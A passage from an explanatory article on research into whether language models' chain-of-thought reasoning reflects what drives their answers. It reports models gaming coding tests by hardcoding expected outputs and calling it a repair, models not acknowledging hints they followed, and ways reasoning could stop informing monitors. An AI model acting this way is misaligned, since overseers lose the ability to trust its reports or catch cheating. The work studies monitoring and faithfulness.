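In a second, more direct test, Jia and colleagues altered the guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared how much each change moved the answer's probabilities. Under standard training, the prompt came to matter more than the reasoning. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the reasoning mattered about as much as the prompt or more, which is good evidence of stronger mediation through the reasoning.

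In the next task, models repaired faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. Under every training method, they learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, although the prompt told them not to. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 percent of the hidden ones. The table almost never appeared in the reasoning after standard training, but it appeared far more often after training with CoT Gradient, FACT or the update mask. The gradient mask didn't help, although it targets the same connection as the update mask, so discouraging the direct route in training isn't always enough to make a model's reasoning show what the model is doing.

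One of the printed examples shows the limits of this kind of openness. The reasoning describes the program as misreading its input, introduces "a corrected version", and then writes out the table. A reader can see the cheating, but the text describes it as a repair. The table was also plainly visible in the final program, so a monitor could have caught the cheating from the answer alone.

The best evidence that such training can make the text more informative comes from a third experiment. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics without any hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. The models trained with CoT Gradient and by the standard method followed the hints about equally often. Under standard training, the model became less likely to acknowledge a hint it had followed, while the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady with CoT Gradient. A reader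 therefore had a better chance of noticing the hint when the model was trained with CoT Gradient.

The update mask blocks attention from the answer to the prompt, but not from the reasoning to the prompt. This gap could matter in larger models. A model could learn to store a hint in the activations of its reasoning tokens and retrieve it when answering, without putting the hint into words. This would count as successful mediation in Jia and colleagues' test of blocked attention, because the answer tokens don't attend to the prompt directly.

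### Training a model to ignore its reasoning

Training can also reduce the indirect effect. To do this for the loan model, a reader of *Do models say what they learn?* proposed starting two runs that are identical except for the applicant's nationality, swapping their reasoning after a random number of tokens, and then letting them continue. A model that relied on the swapped text would lose reward.

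The researcher who ran the loan experiment agreed that the model could have learned to ignore its reasoning. The reader worried that people would assume models will always show the measured mediation. They might transplant reasoning in a larger model, find no bad behaviour, and conclude that the model had no hidden aims, when it had stopped using its reasoning.

Nobody in the discussion tried the swap, but FRODO's training makes the prediction plausible because it uses a similar method to train the opposite behavior. Both methods give the model reasoning that points to the wrong answer for its question. FRODO rewards the answer that follows from the reasoning, while the swap rewards the answer that fits the question. In both, the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true. The reader expected a model trained on swaps to keep writing plausible justifications for its loan decisions,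 even after the justifications had stopped affecting those decisions.
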